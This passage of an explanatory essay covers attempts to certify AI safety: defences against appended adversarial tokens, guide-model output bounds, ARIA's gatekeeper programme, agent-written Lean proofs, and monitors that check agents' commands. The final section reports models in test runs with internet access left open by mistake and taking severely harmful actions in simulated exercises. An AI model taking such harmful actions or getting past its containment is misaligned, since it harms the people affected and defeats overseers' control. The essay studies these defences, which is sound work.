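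Size is the remaining obstacle. The text classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had about 4,000 parameters, while Meta's openly published Llama 3.1, from 2024, has up to 405 billion. The attention mechanism also loosens the bounds at every layer, as it does in the small vision transformers from the same competition. A language model generates its answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so the bounds would get looser over hundreds of passes through the network.

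### Attempts to certify language models

Researchers have obtained guarantees for large models by proving properties of a simple procedure added around the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) did this for attacks that add a string of up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on, and blocks the request if a safety filter flags any shortened version as harmful. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags it, adding such a string cannot get the request through. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered more than 90% of the harmful requests tested.

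*Shh, Don't Say That!* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the chance that a specialised assistant produces text from outside its subject. It combines a large model L with a small guide model G, trained only on texts about the subject. For a prompt x, L proposes an answer y of N tokens. The system returns it only if

L(y | x) ≤ cᴺ · G(y)

where c is a constant that the developer sets. Otherwise L tries again, and after T attempts the system refuses. An answer that fails this condition never gets out. One that meets it has a probability of at most cᴺ · G(y) on each attempt, so for every prompt and every answer

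P(the system returns y | x) ≤ T · cᴺ · G(y)

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no adversarial prompt can raise the limit. A medical assistant might have c = 100 and T = 1. If G gives each of the 20 tokens in a bomb-making instruction a probability of one in a million, the chance that the system returns that instruction is at most (100 / 1,000,000)²⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁰.

This number applies to only one exact wording, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose G gives all 20-token texts about bombs a combined probability of one in a billion. The factor cᴺ is 10⁴⁰, so the formula's upper limit on the chance of producing any of them is 10³¹, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Dangerous medical advice also falls within the assistant's subject, so G may not give it an unusually low probability.

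Another group of methods gives statistical guarantees. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution of prompts, such as questions that differ only in a person's sex or race, with random text in front. It samples prompts from this distribution and calculates a range for the share that produce biased answers. If 50 random prompts produced none, the true share would be below 5.8% with 95% confidence. This works for closed models of any size, but it is ordinary testing with an unusually precise definition of what the sample represents. The bound does not apply to a real attacker, who does not choose prompts at random from that distribution.

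| Approach | Model | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verification competition, 2026 | Classifiers with about 4,000 parameters | Label changes in a region around one sentence |
| Kumar and colleagues | A filter with at least 7 billion parameters | Harmful requests that get through with up to 20 added tokens |
| Emde and colleagues | Up to about 8 billion parameters | The chance of any one off-topic text, for every prompt |
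| Chaudhary and colleagues | Any size | The rate of biased answers over a stated set of prompts |

None of these comes close to proving that a general-purpose model is safe, but a maker could still use them for a narrow product. The bound from Emde and colleagues would suit an airline's booking assistant better than a general chatbot, because almost nothing harmful falls within the subject of booking flights.

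### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that a model's plans are safe without explaining the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

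Suppose an AI system proposes how to run an electricity grid for the next hour. The world model contains the power lines, the physics of the current and the uncertainty about demand. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in a million. The verifier would then have to establish that

P(blackout | plan, w) ≤ 0.000001

for every version w of the world model that is consistent with what the engineers know. If the proof succeeds, the plan goes to the grid. If not, a conventional controller takes over, as in the Simplex design. The system that wrote the plan could be a language model that nobody understands.

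The hardest component to build is the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about symbols do not provide strong guarantees about the physical world, because we lack complete models of things like the human body and cannot measure their starting state precisely enough. For instance, a verifier could not prove that a new molecule is harmless to people, since no model predicts all its effects. Defenders reply that a world model can be conservative instead of complete. For example, it can allow for a range of possible demand, so that the proof has to cover the worst case.

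That reply is convincing for a grid, where engineers already rely on good models, but much less convincing for a system that talks to people. A cautious model of how a depressed patient might respond to a sentence would have to allow almost any response, so no sentence would pass. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the proposal, acknowledged a version of this problem for rush-hour traffic in 2016.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, has been testing the idea since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials. ARIA wanted the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger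 aviation.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. The programme later dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. People can run an openly available model without a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper cannot protect others from their use of it.

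Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA is currently inviting proposals from teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

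ARIA made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so they do not refute the original proposal. But they leave undemonstrated the proposal's central claim that a gatekeeper can make a general-purpose AI safe to use in a critical application. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Proving the output instead of the model

Proofs about what a model writes have advanced much faster. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient checks the proof with a small trusted program, so they don't need to trust the author. Few people used it because writing the proofs was so laborious.

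AI agents have greatly reduced the human time such work takes, as their formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

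Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them, and they shared notes and claimed tasks in an ordinary database instead of the specialised software that had organised the first project. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first, but they had a head start because they received a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first version.

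Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the result. Someone who wants to rely on it has four things to check:

- Lean accepts every step.
- The proof has no placeholders where a step is missing, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms.
- It assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The statement it proves really is Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used a program to compare it with the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean.

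Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort to formalise the theorem, told The Next Web that the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing new about mathematics. The advance in formalisation is the important part for certification, because the proof would be just as valid if the agents had been careless or even dishonest.

The last item on the list is usually the hardest for software, though it is the easiest for Fermat's theorem, whose statement fits on one line and has had the same meaning since the seventeenth century. Suppose an agent writes the control program for an insulin pump and proves that the pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour. A program that never delivers any insulin also satisfies this requirement. The engineers have to specify that the pump delivers the prescribed dose whenever it is within the limit, and what happens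 if a sensor fails or two prescriptions conflict. As Ammann points out, trust then depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to review these most carefully.

Tasks differ in how much of the job a specification can capture:

| Output | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | It computes the published method correctly for every input | Whether the method itself is secure |
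| Plan for an electricity grid | No line exceeds its limit in the model of the grid | Whether the model matches the grid |
| Summary of a patient's file | It includes every entry in the coded list of allergies | Whether it represents the doctors' notes fairly |
| Reading of a chest X-ray | Almost nothing useful | Whether the lung has collapsed |
| Reply to a depressed patient | Almost nothing useful | Whether it helps |

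Software for security and infrastructure is the best candidate for formal guarantees, which is why ARIA starts there. HACMS, an earlier American programme, showed that attackers could not easily break formally verified components, even on a real helicopter. Proofs used to become much harder to write as programs grew, but the Fermat project suggests that agents can now handle the volume. It is less clear whether agents can write specifications that engineers would accept for a large program that keeps changing.

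This route fits existing certification well. Aviation authorities already know how to approve conventional code with written requirements, and a language model that writes such code is not installed on the aircraft. A proof checker could also do much of the independent verification that EASA expects from users of an unqualified AI tool, provided that people review the specification and the authority trusts the checker. But a language model that reads X-rays or answers patients itself is part of the product, and its output is not a program that can be proved correct.

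### Assumptions that fail

Every guarantee depends on assumptions, and the Mythos 5 incident shows how an ordinary assumption can fail. The exercise was supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. Anthropic found four such incidents, involving seven runs of 10 to 34 hours by four models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. A correct proof that the test software confined the models would not have prevented these incidents if it had assumed the connection was closed.

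Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models also ran without the safeguards of its public products, as is normal in such tests. When the company tried other monitors on the records, its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters of its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so isolation still matters.

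For the 1,000-agent Fermat run, Anthropic gave each agent its own computing environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. An authority that accepts containment as evidence could also require automatic attempts to reach the internet from inside the environment, before each run and at intervals during it, and require the run to stop if any attempt succeeded. Seshia and colleagues similarly recommended that cars check, while in use, that the assumptions behind their proofs still hold. An open connection is easy to test for, but there is no comparable signal when a specification lacks a requirement.
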